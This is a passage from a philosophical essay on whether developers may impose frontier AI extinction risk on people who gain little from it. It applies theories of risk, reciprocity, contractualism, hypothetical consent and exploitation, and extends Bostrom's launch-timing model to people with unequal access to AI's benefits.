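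Hansson's reply works for cars and factories largely because the risk to each person is small and people impose such risks on one another. It works for frontier AI only if the risk is also small, or if AI benefits the people left out much more than the objector assumes.

Hansson's rule also requires a developer to give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, rather than show that the risk is worth taking overall, as in conventional risk analysis. A forecast that AI will add trillions of dollars to the world economy is not such a reason until someone explains what it means for her.

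### Roles that go badly together

The individual test leaves out who makes the decision, which Hansson's 2018 ethical risk analysis includes. The analyst first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, and looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. The analyst then weighs risks and benefits for each individual and examines how these are distributed, what rights people have and who has power over whom. Hansson means this to supplement the usual estimates of a disaster's likelihood and severity.

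Most of what is troubling about frontier AI concerns the overlap between the people who are exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide whether to take it. The founder and the farmer are both exposed, but only the founder benefits. Almost none of the people exposed have a say in whether the risk is taken, and many have never heard of it. The founder does decide, and he gains from other people's exposure. So, less directly, does a government that could restrict his company but hopes for tax revenue and a military advantage.

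The mismatch in gains matters for the first and third questions, while the complaint that nobody asked belongs to the second. Paying the farmer would address the mismatch, and a worldwide vote would address the lack of consultation. But under either remedy, the founder would still have a personal interest in going ahead as long as he made the daily decisions about training and safety. Addressing that conflict of interest would require giving someone without a stake the power to stop him.

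The founder's interest matters because he also has some influence over what people believe about the risk. Hansson's analysis covers experts and journalists as well as the three main roles. Suppose the founder hires an expert who estimates the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent instead of 10. The office worker then easily passes the individual test, with an expected gain of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.1. If the expert is wrong, she has been told that a bad deal is good. The farmer still fails the test because he gains nothing, so he has reason to refuse at any probability above zero.

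Some parties are hard to classify as decision-makers or bystanders. An engineer at an AI company earns a high salary and helps build the system, but if she resigned, the company would probably replace her within weeks. The government of a small country has a duty to protect its citizens, but it may have no more influence over a foreign company than they do. Their positions alone don't make either of them a decision-maker.

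### Developers would die too

The founder might reply that he accepts for himself every risk he imposes on the farmer. As we have seen, this answers the complaint that he is gambling with other people's lives from a place of safety. But the legal scholar George Fletcher gives a good reason to doubt that it also makes the risk reciprocal in the way the risks of driving are.

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, contrasts two standards for deciding when tort law should make someone pay for harming another person. Under the standard of reasonableness, the victim gets nothing if the risk's benefits to society outweighed its harms. Under the standard of reciprocity, victims may be compensated for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, which are greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose on the person who injured them. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation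 Classic*, described reciprocity as resting on Kantian principles and reasonableness on utilitarian ones.

One of his main cases is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Building the reservoir was legal, but its owner still had to pay. George Fletcher thinks the decision would have been different in textile country, where many people had mills and reservoirs and so endangered one another. In another case, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm. This was sensible, but he still owed the dock's owner $500 for the damage.

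Fletcher's aircraft example is the closest to AI. Two planes in the same airspace put each other at risk of collision, so the risk is reciprocal. But a pilot imposes a nonreciprocal risk on the people below, because homeowners do nothing to endanger planes. The risk is nonreciprocal even though a pilot whose plane falls on a house is likely to die along with the people inside, because reciprocity depends on who creates the danger for whom. The founder and the farmer would die in the same catastrophe, but only the founder is helping to bring it about. The founder's reply would work better against a rival AI company, since the two companies endanger each other much as two pilots do.

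This complaint is also separate from the mismatch in gains. Fletcher says the social benefits of a risk are irrelevant to whether it is reciprocal. Even if the farmer received a fortune from AI, he would still pose no comparable danger to the founder. Generous benefit-sharing would not resolve this complaint or the complaint about not being asked.

Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for reciprocity. He argues that how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are distributed both override it. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, also thinks tort law should pay more attention to dividing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. On either view, the mismatch between gains and risk matters directly. Both of Slavny's considerations strengthen the farmer's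 case, since he can't avoid the risk and gets none of the benefits. His case would be weaker if AI had made him rich.

Fletcher thinks everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, but he accepts that society may often need to distribute risk unequally, so his theory does not imply that anyone should ban frontier AI. Victims of unequal risk have a claim to compensation, which he calls a "surrogate" for equal security. This compensation is what makes it fair to let nonreciprocal risks go ahead. After an extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so the founder needs some other justification.

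### A right to safety and a right to act

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) looks for such justifications in a theory of rights that draws on Kant and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts at all must accept certain basic rights. In this theory, every person has dignity and therefore an equal claim to the conditions of a self-determined life, such as life, health and freedom.

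Steigleder first explains how a mere risk could violate such a right. Smith finds a pistol on a table and, without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty. Smith still should not have done it, even if Jones never noticed, because a reasonable person would have thought it might be loaded. Likewise, if AI development goes well and the girl never learns of the danger, somebody may still have wronged her by exposing her to it.

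Steigleder holds that every person has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. The first right takes priority because the person who acts can choose whether to take the risk and the people affected can't.

He then divides risks into two classes. Risks to freedom, or F-risks, are those where a general ban would restrict people's actions too much. They include risks of minor harm and of damage that one could almost fully repair. You may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if you are careful and can afford to replace it, but not if it is a signed first edition. F-risks also include some risks of killing a person, as long as the agent can control them. His main example is driving, because a careful driver can be sufficiently confident of not hitting a pedestrian who follows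 the rules.

Steigleder therefore answers the worry about ordinary progress differently. On his account, careful driving does not have to be justified as an exchange of risks. He rejects that defence because it does not cover pedestrians and cyclists who never drive, and he thinks it is hard to check whether all the different risks in a society balance out.

All other risks are risks to well-being, or W-risks, which are forbidden unless there is a sufficient reason to impose them. They include risks that seem controllable but would harm a great many people if control failed. An excellent safety record therefore wouldn't put an AI company's extinction risk in the permitted class.

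Steigleder allows three kinds of reason for imposing a W-risk. One is the direct, informed and voluntary agreement of those affected, which nobody has obtained for frontier AI. Another is that more fundamental rights sometimes take priority. He thinks it is at least conceivable that this could justify imposing a small risk on some people to save others from almost certain harm. But he restricts this to emergencies and excludes practices that permanently impose a risk on some people to help others. Training ever more capable AI systems looks like such a practice, so the exception does not seem to cover imposing AI risk to save the man with incurable cancer.

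The remaining reason is what he calls normative inevitability. A society may accept a dangerous practice if it is needed to prevent greater dangers or better protect people's rights, and if each affected person is better off in this respect. For example, modern food supply and heating depend on risky technologies but protect people from hunger and cold. Reducing other people's risks or increasing their opportunities is not enough.

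This resembles the individual test, but different gains count. The founder's fortune does not help to justify the risk, and a cash payment to the farmer would help only if it made something like his food or health more secure. If AI prevented pandemics that were more dangerous to the farmer than AI itself, that would help to justify the risk even if he never received any money. This justification would therefore fail if AI left some people with more danger than protection, but not merely because wealth was distributed very unequally.

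Steigleder also requires society to insure people against harm from the risk, with larger contributions from those who benefit more. Society cannot meet this condition if the harm is extinction. He gives catastrophic risks special weight and prefers too much precaution to too little, except when the precautions themselves carry a catastrophic risk. A developer who believed that humanity would be defenceless against the next pandemic without AI could appeal to that exception. Steigleder does not explain how to choose between two catastrophic risks.

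### If everyone would die together

Contractualists also refuse to add up gains across people, but their view is less favourable to the farmer. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As Endörfer explains, each person may object only on her own behalf, and it is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It is therefore wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

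*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends a version that compares people's prospects ex ante. Frick's mass vaccination cases suit this approach because one can treat the policy as a separate gamble for each child, with the same risk for each. If the gamble is good for every child, no child has a complaint against it beforehand. The three-person example differs because the gamble is good for the founder but bad for the other two.

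When interests conflict like this, ex ante contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint on each side rather than requiring that everyone benefit. This is how they come to permit air travel over people who never fly. If we take the table's numbers at face value, the founder would lose 89 by stopping and the farmer would lose only 1 by continuing, so the founder would have the stronger complaint. A contractualist could object that missing out on a fortune is a much smaller burden than those numbers imply, because people have stronger reason to care about staying alive than about getting richer.

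But the man with incurable cancer has a complaint that is harder to dismiss. Suppose that he will certainly die without AI, that successful development gives him an even chance of a cure, and that he and the girl would lose equally much by dying. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, going ahead gives him a 45 percent chance of survival and gives her a 10 percent chance of death. His claim is stronger than hers, and it would still be stronger if eight billion people were in her position, because they may not combine their complaints. A utilitarian would object that going ahead would cause, on average, 800 million deaths from extinction and save less than one life in return. The rule against combining complaints was supposed to protect people like the girl, but in this case it leaves them exposed to the risk.

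*On Ex Ante Contractualism* raises another objection to the ex ante view, which is that it has implications contractualists themselves would find very hard to accept. The paper recommends judging risks ex post. Doing so strengthens the complaint of the few people whom aircraft debris will predictably hit, but it adds little to the girl's complaint about losses, because extinction would kill everyone rather than an unlucky few and, unless it is nearly certain, has no predictable victims.

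*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of epistemic risk, which is risk relative to what we know. After a coin has landed under a cup, for example, the chance of heads is still one half relative to what we know, but the objective chance is already zero or one. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be of this kind, if facts about a system's design already settle whether it will turn against people. The objective risk could then be close to zero or close to one, and if it were close to one, the girl's complaint would have almost its full weight. But we would not know which it was, and Steigleder's example of the pistol suggests that we should judge by what a reasonable person could know beforehand.

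The inequality appears only if development succeeds, in which case the farmer is alive and, if AI has not damaged his livelihood, no worse off than before. A contractualist who considered only this outcome might say that he has suffered no harm. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count the risks people had to live under as well as the harms that occur. The farmer could then complain that he lived with the same danger as the founder but gained nothing.

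A chance of benefiting seems to answer this complaint only in part. Suppose the farmer has a one in ten chance of access to a gain of 20, so that his expected gain from success is 2. He now passes the individual test, with 1.8 against 1, but nine out of ten farmers like him will get nothing even if everything goes well. Endörfer raises a similar problem about compensation for aircraft debris. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to the one person in a million who is hit. If people are neutral about risk, the ex ante view gives them no reason to prefer the larger payment, yet it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his 50 cents. After extinction there would be no one left to tell, but if the technology succeeded, a developer could tell the nine farmers who got nothing that they had already had their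 chance. Their complaint would be less serious than the injured man's, because they would have lost only a chance of a benefit.

Contractualists can help these farmers more by comparing different ways of permitting AI. Endörfer sets out three options for air travel: prohibit it, permit it without compensation, or permit it with compensation. If compensation is feasible and costs other people little, those under the flight path can reject air travel without compensation. Similarly, the farmer may be unable to reject frontier AI as such, because the man with cancer needs the cure, but he can reject frontier AI without benefit-sharing if the founder could share the gains at little cost to himself. The man with cancer would still get the cure if the founder kept 99 instead of 100.

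## Whether hypothetical consent survives when everyone gains but some gain far more

If the founder gave up a small part of his fortune, the farmer and the office worker could both pass the individual test. The objector could then no longer say that the gamble is bad for them, and would have to argue that they could refuse it because he gains so much more than they do. Whether that is a good reason depends partly on what hypothetical consent can justify.

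### What an agreement nobody made can justify

The strongest example for hypothetical consent is the unconscious patient. Dworkin's *The Original Position*, a critique of John Rawls's imaginary social contract, describes a doctor who gives a transfusion to a man found unconscious and bleeding. The man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for the transfusion. Dworkin thinks it matters a great deal that the man would have agreed at the time, because he was already inclined to agree and lost nothing when the doctor went ahead without asking.

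Dworkin denies that this reasoning extends to contracts. A hypothetical contract, he writes, "is no contract at all". Suppose that two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He should agree because throwing the hand in is fair, and the fact that he would have agreed to do so before the game adds nothing to that reason. Similarly, someone who did not know on Monday that her painting was valuable might have sold it for $100, but no court should make her sell it at that price on Wednesday, after she has learned its value. A person who would have welcomed AI research before she heard of extinction risk is in much the same position as the painting's owner.

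Enoch admits that hypothetical water cannot quench anyone's thirst, but he thinks hypothetical consent can help us respect a person's deep commitments. He compares the unconscious Christian Scientist with an unconscious man who would have refused a transfusion because he is afraid of needles. Both would have refused, but Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man who fears needles because he does not identify with his fear.

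Enoch also replies to the worry that the patient's reasons, rather than her hypothetical consent, justify treating her. She might have agreed because she fears death, because she loves her family or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whichever reason she has, then the justification is that she would have agreed. Enoch admits that this reply may fail when we ask what someone would agree to if she were rational, because that question is already about her reasons. The objector's first premise is about what people would rationally agree to, so Enoch's defence does little to support it.

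Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, offers a different defence. If someone weeds her garden uninvited and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay it, he has no right to the money, even if he is correct about what she would have done, because only actual consent gives him a right to enforce the bargain. But Stark points out that most moral principles do not depend on actual consent. We must refrain from harming people, for example, whether or not we have agreed to. Hypothetical consent can therefore help to show which principles are justified, although it cannot license anyone to force people to comply with them. On this view, it might show that a principle permitting frontier AI on certain terms is justified, but a government would need some further ground for sending police to protect a data centre from people trying to shut it down.

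Most people exposed to the risk also differ from the patient in that they could be asked for their consent. In another of Enoch's cases, you stop a man from stepping onto an unstable bridge because you share no language and the interpreter has not arrived. Once the interpreter is there, you should presumably talk to the man. Asking billions of adults about AI would be slow and expensive, but they are conscious, and a training run can be delayed, unlike treatment for a bleeding patient. Anyone who relies on Nick Bostrom's comparison of developing superintelligence to risky surgery has to address this difference. Infants and people not yet born cannot answer, so the case for relying on hypothetical consent is stronger for them.

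For everyone else, hypothetical consent is at best a test of whether the terms are good enough, which is where unequal gains could matter.

### Two ways to divide the same gain

Suppose, as before, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, each person's loss is 10, and successful development produces a total gain of 101. The founder could get 97 and the others 2 each, or the founder could get 61 and the others 20 each.

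| | Gain (97/2/2) | Balance | Gain (61/20/20) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 97 | +86.3 | 61 | +53.9 |
| Office worker | 2 | +0.8 | 20 | +17 |
| Farmer | 2 | +0.8 | 20 | +17 |
| Total | 101 | +87.9 | 101 | +87.9 |

Everyone gains in expectation under both splits, and the totals are the same. Neither the individual test nor conventional risk analysis gives a reason to prefer one split over the other.

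If the only alternative is no AI, a self-interested farmer would accept 97/2/2, since 0.8 is better than nothing. A self-interested founder with the same alternative would accept 61/20/20, since 53.9 is also better than nothing. Whoever gets to make the offer can therefore claim the others' hypothetical consent. Dworkin considers a poker player who would have given in to a rule he disliked because he wanted so much to play, and thinks this gives the player no reason to accept the rule now. By the same reasoning, the farmer would settle for 2 because his position is weak, so the prediction that he would do so is very little evidence that 2 is fair.

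The founder might ask what they would all have agreed to before they knew who would own the company. Each would then have had a one-in-three chance of being the founder, and an expected balance of 29.3 under either split. A cautious person would choose 61/20/20, but someone who did not mind the gamble would have no reason to object to 97/2/2. Dworkin replies that a choice made in ignorance is a poor reason to bind people who now know more. The farmer, for example, already knows that he is not the founder. Similarly, before a horse race it might be in my interest to sell you my ticket on an outsider for twice what I paid, but you may not take it from me at that price when the horse is about to win.

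The farmer also has a reason to prefer 61/20/20 that doesn't depend on the founder's fortune. With a gain of 2, he can accept a chance of catastrophe of up to about 17 percent, and with a gain of 20, up to about 67 percent. If the true chance is 20 percent, he has an expected loss of 0.4 under 97/2/2 but an expected gain of 14 under 61/20/20. Someone with a small share therefore has to trust the risk estimate much more. But if the estimate is exactly right, does the farmer still have a complaint?

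### Gaining less than one should

People who write about exploitation have a good reason to think he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that both sides can benefit from this. If a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, the hiker is better off than if they had never met, because she lives, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Similarly, the farmer under 97/2/2 is 0.8 better off than without AI and 16.2 worse off than under 61/20/20.

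To call this exploitation, we need some idea of a fair share. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9 percent of her and the trader's combined gain from the sale, but nobody thinks she is exploiting the trader. So the founder's 98 percent of the net expected gain does not by itself prove that he is exploiting anyone.

Wertheimer's own standard is the price people would pay in a competitive market without special pressure or unequal information. This works fairly well for water, but there is no market where farmers sell permission to endanger them.

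A bargaining model might do better. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If we extend this to three people and multiply the balances in the table, the product is about 55 for the 97/2/2 split and about 15,600 for 61/20/20. An equal split, with about 33.7 each, gives the highest possible product, about 25,200.

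But Nash's model takes everyone's starting position as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tourist who has to sell her phone quickly because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With more time she might get $1,000 for it, but the only buyer she can find will pay at most $200. The model would divide the gains from that sale without taking the burglary into account.

The farmer's starting position may be even worse, because the founder can go ahead without his agreement. The farmer would then bear the risk for nothing, with a balance of −1. A gain of 0.5 improves on that, but it still leaves him 0.55 worse off than without AI. A founder who used −1 as the baseline would be like someone who pushes a passenger overboard and then charges her for the rescue. This baseline is easier to defend for a company whose rivals would create the same danger without it, but only if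 the company's own contribution to the danger is very small.

A defender of 97/2/2 could appeal to what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. On this claim, someone who sells overpriced generators after a hurricane cannot be acting worse than someone who stays at home, because he does more for the victims. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes that Wertheimer rejected the claim. In any case, it covers only deals that both sides consent to and that harm nobody else. Here the farmer has not consented, and the risk falls on the whole world.

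The farmer's lack of consent also matters in another way. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, assumes that an unfair division wrongs the person who gets too little unless something overrides the wrong, and argues that her valid consent does. A worker who knowingly accepts an unfairly low wage, without fraud or coercion, gives up her claim to a better one. If Ferguson is right, the farmer could make 97/2/2 acceptable by agreeing to it, much as an owner can lend out property that others may not take without permission.

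But the farmer has not actually given up his claim, and it does not seem to be enough that he would have. So although "I was not asked" and "the terms are bad for me" are separate complaints, not consulting him makes the second one harder to answer. A developer who gets people's valid agreement might be able to keep an unequal share, but one who relies on hypothetical consent has to offer terms that are fair without anyone giving up a claim.

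Even so, the founder may not be exploiting the farmer. An exploiter gains something from the victim, and the founder may gain nothing from the farmer, who neither works for him nor buys from him. The office worker, who pays for a subscription, is a more plausible victim. Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* reports a study which found that people across the political spectrum think of exploitation as an unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. The founder certainly has power over the farmer, but perhaps he only endangers the farmer and does not use that power to secure an unequal outcome.

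Contractualists can avoid this difficulty because they compare the available ways of permitting an activity and do not need to show that anyone has been exploited. But moving from 97/2/2 to 61/20/20 takes 32.4 from the founder and gives the farmer only 16.2, so if the farmer and the office worker may not combine their complaints, the founder's looks stronger. A contractualist who favours 61/20/20 has to give extra weight to people who would otherwise end up with least, as Rawls does. Many people will find that reasonable, but it does not follow from the idea of justifying a risk to each person.

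### Refusing a gain because others gain more

Suppose the choice really is between 97/2/2 and no AI. If the farmer's refusal stops development, the founder loses 86.3, and the farmer and the office worker each lose 0.8. Philosophers call it levelling down to make the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone, and many regard this as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Here the refusal would also hurt the people it is meant to help. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that preventing an exploitative deal can leave a vulnerable person to "an even worse fate than being exploited".

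This reply does not work against moving from 97/2/2 to 61/20/20, because that move benefits two people. The founder loses 36, and the other two gain 18 each.

Refusal might also lead to better terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the state forbids a lone rescuer to charge an exorbitant fee, he may offer to help for a reasonable one. Such a ban wouldn't work in a highly competitive market, because nobody could afford to charge less. The founder looks more like the lone rescuer, since he would still gain 53.9 after sharing. A company that spends nearly all its revenue competing with rivals might be unable to offer better terms.

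A smaller gap could benefit the farmer even if he received none of the money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats the concentration of power and resources as parts of a single risk. If a fortune of 97 lets the founder choose the farmer's government, the farmer has a reason to want the founder to have less. In principle, the farmer's gain of 2 should already account for this loss of control, but living under someone else's control is hard to quantify.

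The founder's best argument for 97/2/2 is probably that nobody would build the technology without such large rewards. John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that a merchant may charge more for corn at Dunkirk, where there is near famine, than at Ostend, where conditions are normal. Otherwise, Locke thought, the merchant could not cover his losses in bad markets, and that would "quickly put an end to merchandising". An investor in AI can likewise say that most ventures fail and that the rare success has to pay for the others.

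But Locke also thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The need to keep merchants in business justifies the ordinary market price, but not whatever a desperate captain will pay. Likewise, the argument from incentives justifies only the reward needed to get the founder to do the work. If the founder would have done the work for 80, the others could have had 10.5 each, and the need for incentives cannot explain why they got only 2.

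Large rewards can also make the gamble worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the risk of a race for economic or strategic advantage, which makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. If the larger reward raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 17 percent, the farmer's small expected gain under 97/2/2 would disappear.

### Was a fairer arrangement available?

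These arguments suggest the compromise that inequality defeats hypothetical consent only when a fairer and equally effective arrangement was available. If 61/20/20 would produce the same technology at the same risk, the farmer has a good reason to withhold his agreement from 97/2/2, because he can reject that division without anyone losing the technology. If 97/2/2 is the only alternative to no AI, his refusal would be levelling down.

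The economist John Roemer uses this kind of comparison to define exploitation. On his account, one group exploits another only if it dominates that group and there is a feasible alternative in which the dominated group would be better off and the dominant group worse off. The farmer can have a reason to prefer 61/20/20 without proving that the founder dominates him, so the compromise does not need the domination condition.

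Requiring the fairer arrangement to be "equally effective" is too strict, though. Suppose that sharing discourages some investors and reduces the total gain from 101 to 90, with 60 going to the founder and 15 to each of the others. This arrangement is less effective, but it raises the farmer's expected balance from 0.8 to 12.5. It would be strange to tell him that he can't complain about getting 2 because the alternative would have produced a slightly smaller total. A more plausible condition is that the fairer arrangement must benefit the people who have the least, without making a catastrophe more likely.

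Even this has to allow for people outside the example. If sharing the gains delayed development by ten years, the man with incurable cancer might die waiting, and his complaint about the delay could easily be stronger than the farmer's complaint about money. He would have no such complaint if sharing only made the founder less rich.

It is also unclear when an arrangement counts as available. The man selling the anchor cannot excuse his price by saying he refuses to sell for less, because that refusal is what the captain is complaining about. A founder who could build the technology for 61 but holds out for 97 is in the same position. A company that would go bankrupt if it gave away more than a third of its gains has a better excuse. But a government that could tax all the competing companies at once does not share that excuse, and where a company could move abroad to avoid the tax, neither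 do several governments acting together. A fairer arrangement may therefore be available to the states that permit these companies to operate, even if it is unavailable to every company.

The farmer will rarely be able to show that any of this is feasible, since he does not know what the founder's investors would have accepted. Hansson's rule requires sufficient reasons for exposing each particular person to a risk, which suggests that the farmer should not have to show it. The founder has the accounts and wants to impose the risk, so it seems fair to expect him to show why the farmer could not have had more than 2.

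## Calculations of the risk each person could accept

The founder's 97 and the farmer's 2 were invented numbers. To judge whether a real person has reason to accept the gamble, we need to estimate how much AI could benefit her, in the same units as the loss of her life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) measures both in years of life. This working paper is probably the strongest case that nearly everyone exposed to the risk, including the girl in Azerbaijan, has reason to agree to it.

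### Surgery rather than roulette

People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill him, but if it works he gets many more years in better health.

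In the simplest version of the model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes that new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

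(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. It is the individual test again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is the same risk after a successful launch. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m0 of 1/40 and an m1 of 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If life becomes both longer and twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

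In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed with a reader that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary. He had chosen it to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The argument also works with much shorter lives. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 33 percent.

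These thresholds assume that a person values every year equally, however many she already expects to have. Bostrom doubts that most people do, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope that it becomes safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. In this model, further waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to

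(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19 percent. A launch that would start with a 50 percent risk should then wait 9.4 years, and one that would start with a 20 percent risk should wait only eight months. When safety improves very slowly, the model often recommends launching at once, because waiting costs lives and achieves little. (One reader found an error in the paper's table of waiting times. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table has 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

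Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years for about as much as 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 to about 44 percent. The wait in the 50 percent case grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, the advice for that case changes from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

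A better life after the launch, by contrast, favors a shorter wait, since an impatient person wants that life to start soon. If Bostrom makes life twice as good and also assumes that extra years gradually lose some of their value, the wait in the 50 percent case is 8.4 years. Even under these more cautious assumptions, a person would accept about a 21 percent chance at launch that everyone dies.

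Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his models with such a burst, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military programmes, and says that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

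### Who should be in a hurry

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and more to gain, and some of them cannot wait. We put different lifespans into his formula to see how strong this effect is, assuming again that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years.

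Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks such theories favour an earlier launch than his main models do. He suggests this holds for poor countries too, because people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom considers one view on which the weighting would favour the young instead. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. He replies that people may think this only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is a good reason not to impose the view on the old. But a person might still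 hold it about her own life, and then the promise of 1,400 years would give her much less reason to gamble.

On Bostrom's account, the girl's poverty is a reason for her to want superintelligence sooner. This is nearly the opposite of the Kantian objection, according to which she has the least reason of anyone to agree.

### If the cure might not reach you

Bostrom's argument about the poor depends on their receiving the benefits. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than other people, and that those who take part in a successful launch might win a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, but he leaves these questions outside the scope of the paper. (His earlier paper with Dafoe and Flynn did take them up.)

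A small addition to his model brings them in. The calculation that follows is not Bostrom's. Let a be a person's access probability, and suppose that a successful launch changes nothing for those who miss out, who still have 40 years. The launch then raises her life expectancy if

(1 − x) × (1,400a + 40(1 − a)) > 40

The table gives the highest risk that passes this test, along with the results for a 3 percent discount rate and for a success that brings only 60 years.

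| Access probability | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for 1,400 years gives some support to rapid development, since even a one in a hundred chance of access would justify a 25 percent risk. But that result relies heavily on the enormous value assigned to such a long life. At the 77 percent threshold in the row above, a person has a 77 percent chance of dying at once, a 21 percent chance that nothing changes for her and a 2 percent chance of the long life. I doubt many people would think this a good bet. In the other two columns, someone with a one in ten chance of access can accept a risk of only 5 to 7 percent.

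The average can also rise when many people gain nothing. Suppose only a tenth of humanity will live for 1,400 years after a success. Average life expectancy is then 176 years. If nobody knows in advance who that tenth will be, everyone has a threshold of 77 percent. If everyone knows, the average is the same, but a tenth of humanity has a threshold of 97 percent and the rest have a threshold of zero. One reader of Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. That would raise the average from 40 years to about 40.0005, and everyone else would have a threshold of zero.

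The real position is probably somewhere in between, since medicines tend to get cheaper and spread. Late access is much better than none. If the treatments reached the girl 20 years after everyone else, and she had the same 40 years left as the average person, her threshold would fall only from 97 to 95 percent without discounting, but from 44 to about 21 percent with it. But the assumption that nothing changes for people who miss out may be too optimistic. If AI put them out of work and shortened their lives, they would be worse off even after a perfectly safe launch.

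Greater need can make up for some lack of access. If success would make the girl's life ten times better as well as longer, a one in a thousand chance of access would give her a threshold of about 26 percent, compared with 3 percent if the quality of her life stayed the same. A comfortable shareholder who was certain of access, but whose life would only become twice as good, would have a threshold of almost 99 percent. So the poor have more reason to hurry than the rich only if being poor does not greatly reduce their chances of access.

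### Why beneficiaries accept more danger

People with different chances of access also disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the undiscounted model implies that someone with 40 years left who is certain of access should want a launch after about 9 years. With the same 40 years left, someone with a one in ten chance of access should wait about 11.5 years, someone with a one in a hundred chance should wait about 22, and someone with no chance should never want a launch.

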